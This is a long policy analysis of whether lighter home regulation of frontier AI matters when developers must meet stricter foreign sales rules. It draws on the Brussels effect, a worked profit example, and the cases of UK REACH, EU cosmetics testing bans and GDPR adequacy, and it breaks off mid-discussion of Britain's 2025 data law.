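# Can a country regulate frontier AI lightly when its models must meet stricter foreign rules?

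## How a foreign rule reaches a developer at home

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI models, and the rules differ a good deal between countries. The companies that build these models sell them abroad, so they must satisfy the law of every country where they sell as well as the law of the country where they work. A government that chooses light rules therefore decides only part of what its developers have to do.

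Suppose a laboratory trains a model in a home country that imposes few duties, and sells access both there and in a second country whose law requires safety tests and documentation. If the laboratory wants the second country's customers, it will do the tests. If it then finds it simplest to sell the tested model everywhere, the light home law may change nothing. The home law could change a lot if the laboratory can cheaply keep an untested version for customers at home, or if it has no foreign customers.

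A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify one by the computing power used to train it. A country has a lighter regime for such models when its safety rules legally require less than those of a market where its developers sell, so a country with a long AI statute can still have the lighter regime.

### Selling in a place and working in a place

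A market-access rule, such as a toy safety law, applies when someone sells or supplies a product in a territory, wherever the product was made. A place-of-activity rule applies when someone does something inside the territory, such as hiring a worker, running a factory or training a model. A foreign company that employs people in Europe must follow European labour law for those people, but it can still offer shorter holidays at home.

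A rule can be triggered by one activity and regulate another. The EU's emissions scheme for aviation, as first designed, required airlines to buy permits for every flight that took off from or landed at a European airport. On a flight from San Francisco to London, then still inside the EU, about 9 percent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for all of them. It could have avoided this only by not landing in London, wherever it based the aircraft. A law on the sale of AI models can likewise make sale conditional on facts about a training run that took place on another continent. This is still a market-access rule, so the developer gains nothing by moving the data centre.

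### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU sets rules for much of the world's commerce without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. The effect has two forms. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply an EU rule to their products worldwide, although it covers only EU sales. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments write laws modelled on an EU rule. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because exporters that have already paid to meet the strict standard have a reason to lobby for it at home, where some of their competitors have not.

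*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, lists five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread like this: a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, a preference for strict ones, a target that cannot easily escape them, and non-divisibility, which means that companies cannot cheaply split their production or conduct between markets. Bradford said in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), that non-divisibility is the most important of the five to the argument. Without it, a strict jurisdiction gets compliance only within its own territory.

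The size of a foreign market matters mainly as a share of a given company's sales. An EU directive on scrapped cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese makers with a strong European presence adapted to it. The best-known estimate for AI, from Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world market, although the paper's concluding range is 5 to 20 percent. Both figures cover AI of every kind and predate ChatGPT, so they are a rough guide at best to what a frontier developer earns in Europe. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue there would be unlikely to leave over a modest compliance bill, but one that earns a fiftieth might.

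Regulatory capacity is harder to be confident about. Large fines are easy to legislate, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act allowed fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Skilled staff are harder to get. The Commission expected the draft to require between 1 and 25 extra people per member state. The same draft required training data to be "free of errors", a standard no large data set meets. Regulatory capacity is probably harder to achieve for frontier models than for most products, because many of the people who know how to test the models work for the companies that make them.

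The preference for strict rules holds by definition wherever the home regime is lighter, but it may not hold on every point. One country may be stricter about testing and another about data. A company that cannot sell a different version of its product in each country must then meet both requirements, so it faces a tougher standard than either government wrote.

Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can move. For example, a shipping company chooses the flag it sails under, and a corporation chooses where to incorporate. People in Berlin will not move abroad to use a less regulated chatbot, though a few may disguise their location. Training a frontier model, however, takes chips, electricity and engineers, and none of these has to be near the customers. The condition that the target cannot escape therefore holds for rules on selling a model but looks much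 weaker for rules on training one. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expected that if EU rules applied to research and development regardless of whether a product reached the market, research would move out of the EU and take talent with it.

The remaining question is divisibility, or whether a company can treat one market differently from the rest, and for frontier models the answer is mixed. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Film distributors, by contrast, sold the same film on DVDs with different region codes. A frontier model is like the merger during training, because nobody wants to pay for a second training run to satisfy one market. Once trained, it is more like the DVD. The developer can roughly establish where each account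 is located, and geofencing, which means limiting who can use a model by place, is cheap compared with a second training run.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, well before the AI Act passed, and based it on the Commission's draft of April 2021. They recast Bradford's conditions as two decisions for a company facing a strict new law. The company must decide whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant one for the rest of the world.

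The second decision depends largely on what they called early forking. A compliant version of an AI system can diverge from a non-compliant one at any stage of development, from design and data collection through training, fine-tuning and testing to the user interface. If a rule concerns the training data, the versions diverge before training and the company may have to train two models. If a rule requires only that users know they are talking to a machine, a line of text in the interface is enough, and the company can show it only to Europeans. Tesla forked late to comply with a European rule on driver assistance. A software update cut back Autopilot features in European cars and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

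Many of the draft's duties applied to the company's procedures more than to the product. A study for the Commission put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year. That is small next to the cost of a frontier training run, and most of it does not grow with the number of customers, so Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that companies would run one such system worldwide. They also gave a speculative reason why some companies might separate their products instead. If a company discovers a fault through its European risk checks, an American court may expect it to have fixed the fault in America too. Some companies might therefore separate their products so that a fault found in the European version is not evidence of one in the version sold at home.

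They concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act. They were most confident about products such as medical devices, which manufacturers already tend to make in one version for the whole world, and least confident about credit scoring and government uses, where markets are national. For "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models, they judged an effect "likely for some". This depended on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether compliance required changes as early as training, and whether the final law would cover general-purpose models, which were absent from the 2021 draft. The Act adopted in 2024 places duties directly on the developers of these models, which resolves the question of coverage.

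Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, does not share this expectation, arguing that AI is a poor match for the earlier cases because its risks are so uncertain and because a few giants may not come to dominate its market as they did the internet economy. Crum expects governments to watch each other and copy selectively, with the EU as one influence among several. The early signs in the article fit this view. A declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns without mentioning the Act, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The Commission was also considering a pause in implementing the Act, under pressure from Washington and European companies. This evidence is about governments, so it bears mostly on the de jure effect and is little help in predicting whether a laboratory will ship one version or two.

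### Races to the bottom, races to the top

Economists and political scientists argued over whether trade weakens or strengthens regulation long before anyone applied these ideas to AI. The pessimistic view is that trade causes a race to the bottom. Firms in strict countries bear higher costs, so they lose business to firms in lax countries or move there themselves. The environmental version is usually called the "pollution haven", the term used by ICCT (2017), a research organisation on clean transport. According to UC Press's summary, critics of globalisation argue that countries then weaken their labour and environmental standards to keep existing contracts or attract new ones.

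In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite tendency and named it the California effect. California has a large market and strict environmental and consumer rules. Manufacturers had to meet those rules to sell there, and since one production line is cheaper than two, they had an incentive to build everything to the Californian standard. The California effect is the Brussels effect within a single federation. Bradford built on it by adding regulatory capacity and the immobile target to Vogel's market size and economies of scale.

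The evidence favours Vogel, with an exception that matters here. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of *Trading Up*, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom dispute it. Bradford also notes that businesses have not fled to pollution havens in large numbers. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a 2012 study by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, supports Vogel more directly. It found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stringent emission standards tend to have more stringent standards themselves. The study shows only a correlation, but one that the theory predicts.

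The exception is a study of US states. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined each state's spending on pollution abatement between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two results need not conflict. An emission standard for cars is a market-access rule, so a carmaker in Ohio or São Paulo must meet it to sell cars where it applies. Spending on pollution abatement goes largely to cleaning up factories, and a factory in Ohio can sell goods in Los Angeles without meeting California's rules for factories. Some of the scholars whom Bradford disputes had already argued that the California effect works for rules about products but mostly fails for rules about how they are produced. On that reading, whether to expect a race up or down in the regulation of frontier models depends on how legislators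 define what triggers a rule.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a laboratory can earn 60 at home, where the rules are light, and 40 in a strict foreign market. Complying with the foreign law costs a fixed F = 3 for testing, documentation and lawyers. If the laboratory also sells the compliant model at home, it loses h = 1 there, because some home customers would have preferred the unrestricted model and because some compliance work grows with the number of users. Building and maintaining a separate version for home customers would instead cost D = 5. D measures divisibility, so a lower D means the laboratory can split its product more easily.

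The laboratory has three options. The last column shows what happens if the foreign standard makes the model much less attractive at home, so that h rises to 8.

| Option | Profit when h = 1 | Profit when h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant version everywhere | 60 + 40 − 3 − 1 = 96 | 60 + 40 − 3 − 8 = 89 |
| Two versions | 60 + 40 − 3 − 5 = 92 | 60 + 40 − 3 − 5 = 92 |
| Leave the foreign market | 60 | 60 |

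With h = 1, the laboratory earns 96 by selling the compliant model everywhere, even though no home law requires it to do so. This is a small example of the de facto Brussels effect. With h = 8, the laboratory keeps two versions.

Both ways of staying in the foreign market bring in 100 and incur the cost F, so the laboratory uses one version when h is less than D. Staying beats leaving when 60 + 40 − F, minus the smaller of h and D, exceeds 60. The home revenue cancels, so the laboratory serves the foreign market when its revenue there exceeds F plus the smaller of h and D. That threshold is 4 when h = 1 and 8 when h = 8. A foreign market worth 40 is well above both thresholds. The American carmakers were roughly in the position of a laboratory whose foreign market is worth 3, which is below both.

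The same arithmetic puts a price on the home country's lightness. Suppose the home government copied the foreign law exactly. The laboratory would have to sell the compliant model at home as well, and would earn 100 − F − h. When h = 1 that is 96, the same as before, so the lighter regime was worth nothing to this laboratory. When h = 8 it is 89 against 92, so lightness was worth 3. For an exporter that stays in the strict market, the value of a lighter home regime is h − D when that is positive and zero otherwise. (A second regulator would add some paperwork of its own, which the example ignores.)

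A laboratory cannot escape a rule on foreign sales by moving its training. F is the cost of qualifying to sell abroad, the loss h depends on home customers, and D depends on maintaining two products, so none of them changes with the location of the data centre. If moving costs 2, the laboratory that earned 96 now earns 94 and gains nothing from the move. It can, however, escape a place-of-activity rule, which applies where the training happens. Suppose a laboratory trains in the strict country, and that country imposes an extra burden of 6, in delay or permits, for training on its soil. The laboratory earns 96 − 6 = 90 if it stays and 96 − 2 = 94 if it moves, so it moves. In general, it moves when the local burden on training exceeds the cost of relocating.

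A country's rules about sales neither attract training runs nor drive them away, because they apply wherever the developer trains its models. Developers elsewhere already benefit from light rules on what they sell in the country, and a developer that leaves a strict country must still obey its sales rules to keep its customers there.

The three variables simplify real cases. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that outside the EU a compliant product competes with non-compliant ones, so h can grow quickly if compliance makes a model slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests. h can also be negative if buyers at home see foreign compliance as a sign of quality. The laboratory then gains by selling the compliant version everywhere, even if a second version would cost nothing. F is uncertain when regulators have not yet settled what compliance means, and a developer can respond by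 launching at home first and abroad some months later, which the table does not include.

### Developers and models beyond the rule's reach

The logic applies only to a developer with foreign sales to lose. A laboratory that sells only at home earns 60 in the example, and would earn 60 − 3 − 1 = 56 if its government copied the foreign law, so the lighter regime is worth 4 to it. The exporter gains nothing from the lighter regime, which gives it a motive to lobby for the stricter law, since that would cost its home-only rivals 4 each. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that this motive matters much in practice, because they knew of only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that had demonstrably spread abroad this way.

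Some industries are purely domestic. European rules on metals had no Brussels effect because hardly any metal companies sold across regions, and none applied the rules outside Europe. In 2022, most of the dominant Chinese technology companies operated only in China, and those that operated abroad tended to already have separate products for foreign customers. A young company may also sell only at home until it can afford the fixed cost of going abroad.

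Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, before or without releasing it. A laboratory can use a model this way for months to write code and run experiments without triggering a rule that applies only when the model is sold. If the laboratory later sells the model, the foreign law may require an account of how it trained and tested it, and that prospect may make the laboratory more careful during development. If it never sells the model, a pure market-access rule never applies, however large the company's other foreign revenues are. The law of the place where the laboratory works then governs the model's safety, and in a lighter regime that law may require very little.

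## Chemicals: EU REACH and Britain's separate regime

Strict EU rules on the sale of chemicals have applied since 2007, when REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, Regulation 1907/2006) took effect. Britain helped create REACH and applied it for more than a decade. After leaving the EU, it started its own version, UK REACH, in January 2021. The two regimes began with nearly the same text, but Britain has since added far fewer restrictions. Britain's experience therefore helps show how much companies benefit from a lighter regime at home when their main foreign market is stricter.

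### How REACH works

A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it, a principle called "no data, no market". The registration file describes the substance's hazards and uses, and the testing requirements rise at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A producer of two tonnes needs fairly simple laboratory tests. From 10 tonnes, a company must also write a chemical safety report, and from 100 tonnes it generally needs longer animal studies, some lasting 90 days. Companies that handle the same substance share the cost of the studies, often through a consortium that controls access to them.

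Registering a substance does not mean that regulators have approved it. ECHA checks a sample of the files, national authorities evaluate substances that worry them, and either process can lead to a demand for more tests. The EU also keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens. It moves some of them to an authorisation list, and after a set date nobody may use those without permission. According to the campaign group CHEM Trust, applicants must show either that they can adequately control the risks or that the benefits outweigh them. The EU can also restrict a substance, which bans or limits it for everyone, often in imported goods too.

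A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register in its own name. Either each of its EU customers registers as an importer, or the manufacturer appoints an "only representative", a person or company based in the EU that takes over the importers' duties. With a representative, one file covers all its EU customers.

REACH combines market-access rules with place-of-activity rules. A factory in Antwerp that exports everything to Brazil must still register because it manufactures in the EU, but it could avoid registration by moving abroad. A factory in São Paulo cannot avoid registration while it sells in Antwerp. Authorisation depends even more on place. A company that chrome-plates taps in Germany needs authorisation to use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen. A competitor in Turkey does not, and it can sell its taps in Germany because the finished plating contains no chromium trioxide.

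### Britain's second register

When Britain left EU REACH, companies had already registered about 20,000 of the substances on the British market with ECHA. Britain's new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not receive the data, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the British environment department. UK REACH required companies to register the same substances again with HSE.

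Many British firms did not own the existing studies and would have had to buy access from the EU consortia. Defra's impact assessment, *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), put the total cost at £2.17 billion, an average of £103,000 for each of 21,000 substances. The total is about 6 percent of one year's turnover in the British chemical sector. Defra's later paper rounds the estimate to £2 billion and gives a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion.

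Even that range may be too narrow. The central estimate assumes that registering in Britain would cost 67 percent of what it cost in the EU, because some firms already own the data or can get it cheaply from trading partners. A small survey by consultants suggested 22 percent, which would bring the total to roughly £700 million.

The government responded by postponing the deadlines. Defra traces the earlier ones, and the newest are in *RPC Opinion* (2026) from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's impact assessments.

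| Year of decision | Deadlines for full registration |
|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

The department valued the latest delay at £83 million, mostly because later costs count for less. The Regulatory Policy Committee accepted the case for delay but asked why Britain needs a new system if HSE can consult the EU's data in the meantime.

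The long-term answer is the "alternative transitional registration model", under which a company registering an existing substance submits hazard conclusions, such as the level of exposure that causes no harm, without the studies behind them. ECHA already publishes many of these conclusions, and HSE can demand the full data later if it needs them. By the 2024 estimate, the model would cut the average cost per substance from £103,000 to about £28,000. The total would fall by 71 percent to about £600 million, which is close to the industry's own figure. Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill* reports that an alliance of trade associations has complained that the remaining cost is too high.

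The industry had asked in 2021 for something closer to a permanent exemption for these substances. The government refused, partly because the regulator, rather than companies, would have become responsible for showing that a chemical is safe. It settled its policy on the new model in March 2026, and a consultation on the legal text closed on 10 November (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*).

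Cheap registration affects how easily Britain can depart from EU decisions. In April 2026 the environmental coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link asked how HSE could credibly reach a different view of a substance's hazards from the EU's without the underlying studies. The department replied that HSE classifies hazards through a separate process and draws on a broad range of evidence. That approach can work for the occasional disputed substance but would be hard to sustain for hundreds, so the cheaper model works best if Britain usually follows the EU.

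The government now plans to align its decisions with the EU's unless there are "compelling reasons to diverge", and to have the wider reform in force by December 2028. Baker (2026) reports in *UK to prioritise alignment with EU on chemicals regulation* that officials at a trade show in May narrowed the exception to "very exceptional circumstances". The department has given one example of a compelling reason, protecting essential national infrastructure, and has yet to define the rest.

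### Thirteen restrictions to one

By December 2025 the EU had adopted 13 restrictions since the split and Britain had adopted one, according to a CHEM Trust count in Green Alliance's *What has happened to British chemicals regulation since Brexit?* (2025). The EU measures covered microplastics added to products, lead in PVC and carcinogens in synthetic football pitches. The British measure, a ban on lead ammunition, took four and a half years and cost more than £1 million of public money. Over the same period the EU added 42 chemicals to its list of substances of very high concern and Britain added none to its own. Both organisations campaign for stronger rules, but the government also says UK REACH has operated "much more slowly" than the EU's version.

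The EU has since added at least two more. It restricted lead in fishing weights and lures on 12 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission restricts lead in fishing weights and lures to protect people* (2026). Days later it banned lead gunshot, as The Brussels Times reported in *Landmark EU lead gunshot ban targets 550,000 tonnes of pollution* (2026). Britain's gunshot ban starts earlier, in April 2029, and also covers large-calibre bullets, according to ShootingUK's *Lead ammunition ban* (2026). The EU's ban starts in December 2033, according to ShootingUK's *EU lead shot ban 2033* (2026), and does not cover bullets.

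Britain's next restriction would cover PFAS, a family of very long-lived chemicals, in firefighting foam. Jones Day expects a decision in 2027 (*United Kingdom launches its first national strategy to tackle PFAS*, 2026). The EU adopted its own foam restriction in October 2025. In July, the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) listed six more EU restrictions in their final stages.

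Britain did not plan most of this lighter regulation. The government calls the divergence "unintended", and Green Alliance blames a shortage of staff and data. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records completed compliance checks on 51 files for new substances in five years, which fits that explanation. A country can therefore end up with lighter rules because it has to take over, with fewer people, work that a larger regulator used to do for it.

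### What the lighter regime saved, and for whom

A British company that sells only at home can keep using an ingredient that the EU has banned but Britain has not, which saves it the cost of reformulating. Nobody seems to have estimated the total saving, and the department's assessments cover the cost of registrations, not restrictions. The company is worse off on registration. If it had already registered with ECHA, staying in the EU system would have cost it little more, while the new British model adds an average of £28,000 per substance. For a substance that is new to the market, UK REACH requires the same hazard data as EU REACH.

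An exporter gained less, because it must still meet every EU restriction on what it sells in the EU and keep a valid EU registration, usually through an only representative. If it manufactures in Britain, it must also register there. Copying EU rules at home does not remove this duplication. The Chemical Industries Association, which had wanted Britain to stay inside the EU system, points out that alignment does not guarantee easy access to the single market. The EU would also have to accept British registrations as equivalent to its own, which it has not offered to do. Britain could recognise EU registrations without the EU's agreement, and BASA asks it to do so in full in *Alignment on REACH bans, authorisations and restrictions alone won't save UK-EU chemicals*.

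Exporters could save money where the British rule covers how a product is made rather than the product itself. Green Alliance finds that Britain has generally been more lenient than the EU about industrial uses of substances on the authorisation list. A British company that chrome-plates taps benefits from this leniency even if it sells all of them in Germany.

Most British exporters of the substances themselves have no such opening. Of the 241 respondents to the government's consultation, 93 exported substances to the EU or its close partners and 128 imported from them. The government concluded that divergence had been "detrimental to our sector" because the two markets are so integrated. The lighter restrictions were worth little to these companies, and the second register cost them money.

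The second register can also drive suppliers away. A registration costs about the same whether the customer is large or small, so a foreign maker that earns £30,000 a year from a speciality chemical in Britain may stop selling it there. The government gave this as one reason for the new model, because losing an ingredient can disrupt every manufacturer that depends on it.

### Why Northern Ireland kept the EU's rules

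UK REACH covers only England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland still applies EU REACH under the Windsor Framework, an agreement between the UK and the EU that keeps the Irish land border open and lets Northern Irish firms sell in both markets. New EU chemical rules therefore still take effect in part of the UK.

Politicians in Northern Ireland have twice tried to stop new EU laws with the "Stormont Brake", a procedure for objecting to them. The first attempt concerned mercury in dental fillings and ended with the EU granting ten extra years. The second concerned new EU hazard classes, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The British government refused to use the brake in January 2025 and promised to consult on a consistent regime for the whole country.

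HSE had decided not to adopt those hazard classes unless they became a global standard. By October 2026 it intended to adopt all six to match Northern Ireland, as a minister confirmed in the UK Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026), a written answer. This is a de jure Brussels effect that Bradford's five conditions do not cover, because the pressure came from the government's wish to avoid two sets of labels within the UK.

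### Did strict rules move factories?

Some studies find that production moves when environmental rules tighten. The clearest evidence comes from American air pollution law, which sets stricter controls on factories in counties with dirty air. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Michael Greenstone (2002) compared polluting plants in those counties with plants elsewhere, using 1.75 million observations from 1972 to 1987. The strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to the others. The national loss was smaller because some of that activity moved to other American counties.

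In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna used the same law to study whether firms moved production abroad. She followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent. These firms did not favour developing countries, as they would have if they were simply looking for lax rules.

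Trade data show a modest effect too. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change in net imports attributed to regulation equaled about 10 percent of the growth in trade. The paper also explains why earlier researchers often found no effect. Industries that are hard to move can attract strict rules, which hides the effect in a simple comparison.

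All three studies examine place-of-activity rules on air pollution from factories. None tests whether a rule on sales, such as a REACH restriction, leads firms to move production elsewhere. The closest evidence on REACH is a 2015 survey for the European Commission, which the British impact assessment cites. Between 69 and 78 percent of chemical firms absorbed the cost of registration, about a fifth raised prices, and 13 percent altered production. These figures are self-reported, and altering production need not mean moving it.

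Energy prices are a more plausible cause of the European industry's recent troubles. Chemical plants use gas as both a fuel and a raw material, and Mario Draghi's report *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) found that European companies paid four to five times the American price for it. Even the original £2.17 billion estimate of UK REACH's cost, spread over a decade, comes to about 0.6 percent of the British sector's turnover each year.

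Energy may not explain everything either. Misato Sato and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2015), in *Asymmetric Industrial Energy Prices and International Trade*, studied 62 industries in 42 countries from 1996 to 2011. When the energy price gap between two countries widened by 10 percent, imports rose by only 0.2 percent. The gap after 2022 was far outside the range they studied, so that estimate may not apply. There is no sign in Britain that lighter restrictions made up for expensive energy. SABIC announced in June 2025 that it would close its Teesside cracker, a plant that makes basic chemicals, and ExxonMobil announced that November that it would close its ethylene plant in Fife.

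### One safety study for many regulators

Countries can keep separate laws without repeating every test. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had a Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by an OECD method and follows the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, regulators in the other members must accept the study. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the agreement.

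Trust in the data depends on inspection. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and the participating countries periodically review each other's inspectors. A regulator in Tokyo can then rely on a rat study from Lyon without sending inspectors to France. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated the net savings to governments and industry at more than €309 million a year, up from the OECD's 2010 estimate of about €150 million.

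The agreement covers the data but leaves the decision to each government, so two regulators can read the same study and set different limits. It also doesn't change who owns the data. Britain is a member, so HSE has to accept a valid study from a German laboratory, but a British company still needs the owner's permission to submit it. The £2 billion estimate was therefore largely the cost of access to old studies, which mutual acceptance could not have prevented.

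### Cosmetics and animal tests abroad

The EU's cosmetics rules show that a sales rule can affect laboratories on other continents. The EU banned animal tests of finished cosmetics on its territory in 2004 and of their ingredients in 2009. Companies could still have run the same tests abroad and sold the resulting products in Europe, so the EU also banned the sale of cosmetics that companies had tested on animals to meet its cosmetics law. It phased in the sales ban from 2009 and completed it in March 2013.

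The Court of Justice considered a gap in this wording in case C-592/14. Three companies had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell cosmetics in China and Japan. Their trade association, the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, asked whether they could sell products with those ingredients in Britain, then a member state. It argued that the EU ban did not apply because the companies had run the tests to satisfy Chinese and Japanese law.

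In September 2016 the court held that the ban can apply when a company uses the results of such tests to prove a product's safety for sale in the EU, wherever the tests took place. Running the tests does not by itself trigger the ban. A company may test a cream on animals for the Chinese market and sell the same cream in Paris if it proves the cream safe by other means. It can thus sell one product under both laws by keeping separate safety evidence for each.

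The ban also applies only under cosmetics law. REACH can require animal tests on an ingredient to protect the workers who handle it, even if cosmetics are its only use. The EU's General Court confirmed this in 2023 in a case brought by the manufacturer Symrise.

A law on selling AI models could likewise refuse to accept certain kinds of safety evidence. It would govern only the evidence the developer needs to sell the model, and other research in the same building could continue.

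### Where AI models differ

Test results go out of date much faster for frontier models than for chemicals. A molecule does not change, so a sound study from 1995 can still support a registration today. Developers update frontier models often, and a new tool or a better prompt can change what an existing model can do. Chemical laboratories also use agreed methods that regulators have refined over decades. AI evaluation has no methods as settled, although safety institutes have begun to test models together.

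Complying with two regimes should cost less in AI than in chemicals. Duplicate registration was expensive for British chemical firms mainly because so many of them relied on studies owned by others. A frontier developer runs or commissions most of its own tests, so it can cheaply give the same results to a second government if both governments ask for similar things. There are also only a handful of frontier developers with a few models each, compared with some 3,500 chemical businesses in Britain and about 20,000 substances.

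REACH also covers some substances that a company never sells. Registration depends on the tonnes a company manufactures as well as the tonnes it imports, so a company that makes a substance only for its own processes usually has to register it, though some intermediates face lighter requirements. An AI law that applies only to sales does not cover models that a company deploys only internally.

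## Data protection: the GDPR and the countries that trade data with Europe

A British chemical exporter has to meet REACH regardless of how strict British law is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe, but under it the EU also judges the laws of the countries that European data goes to. A government that loosens its data law too far can make it harder for every company in the country to receive that data, including companies that protect it well.

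### Who has to comply

Article 3 of the GDPR determines which companies the regulation covers. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) distinguish four cases, by whether the company and its users are inside or outside the EU. A company established in the EU must comply for all its users, even those in Brazil. Under Article 3(2), a company outside the EU must comply for people in the EU if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour there. The GDPR excludes only companies outside the EU dealing with users outside the EU.

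To decide whether Article 3(2) covers a foreign website, regulators consider whether the company means to serve Europeans, and look at its language, currency and marketing. It is not enough that someone in Lyon can open the site. A shop in Ohio that advertises in German and charges in euros probably has to comply, while one that delivers only within the United States does not. The EU's previous law, from 1995, applied to a foreign company only if it used equipment in the EU. National maximum fines under that law ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. The GDPR raised the limit to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

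Article 3(2) is a market-access rule. The rule for companies established in the EU is closer to a place-of-activity rule, because it applies even when their customers are outside the EU. A company can escape the second rule by moving, and it may not have to move much of its business.

### Facebook moves its contracts

Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary. Under that arrangement, the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*. In April 2018, a month before the law took effect, Facebook was moving the contracts of 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to its American parent company. US law would then govern their use of the site, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion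 users out of reach of new European privacy law*.

Facebook denied that this made any practical difference. According to Gizmodo Australia, it told Reuters that it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere" and had made the change because EU law requires specific wording in privacy notices. Even if that was true, a member in Nairobi now had to rely on Facebook's promise instead of the legal right she would have had under European law.

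To do this, Facebook only had to rewrite its terms of service, without moving any engineers or servers. The Irish company went on serving Europeans, for whom Article 3(2) would have required compliance anyway. An AI law that applied to the subsidiary that signs the customer's contract would be about as easy to escape. If the law applied where the chips run, the developer would at least have to use chips in another country to escape it.

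### What adequacy requires of a country

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The restriction applies, for example, to a Spanish hotel chain that keeps its bookings on a server in Leeds. The simplest legal basis for such a transfer is an adequacy decision, the European Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The country's laws must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU renews post-Brexit data decision* (2025). Under an adequacy decision for the UK, the hotel chain can send data to Leeds as easily as to Paris.

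If the destination country lost adequacy, the chain could still send data there under standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved, but it would have to check whether that country's law undermines them. Large companies do this routinely, but for a small firm the legal work may cost more than the contract with its foreign supplier is worth.

Besides the rules for companies, the Commission assesses whether the regulator is independent and what the intelligence services may collect, and companies cannot fix problems in those two areas by improving their own conduct. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the adequacy decision behind Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for American companies, largely because of US surveillance law. Facebook's parent, Meta, kept sending data to the United States under contract clauses, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion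 for doing so. The Commission approved a replacement scheme that July, again only for companies that sign up.

A country can get some form of adequacy without copying the GDPR, as the American schemes show. The legal scholar Schwartz (2019) examined several such cases and found that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU negotiated with each country and accepted different ways of meeting the requirement. How much lighter a country's rules can be therefore depends partly on bargaining, and a government cannot know the exact limit in advance.

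### Britain: a looser copy of the GDPR

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, under the name UK GDPR. The Commission adopted adequacy decisions for Britain in June 2021. They were the first such decisions with an expiry date, set four years later, because Britain was now free to change its law.

Britain changed its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets companies make important decisions about people by computer alone in more situations, as long as they tell the person and let them contest the decision and reach a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A company may also process data for some listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without first weighing its interest against the individual's. When someone asks for a copy of their data, the company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. The Act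 also allows some website cookies without consent and lets ministers approve transfers to countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than Britain's.

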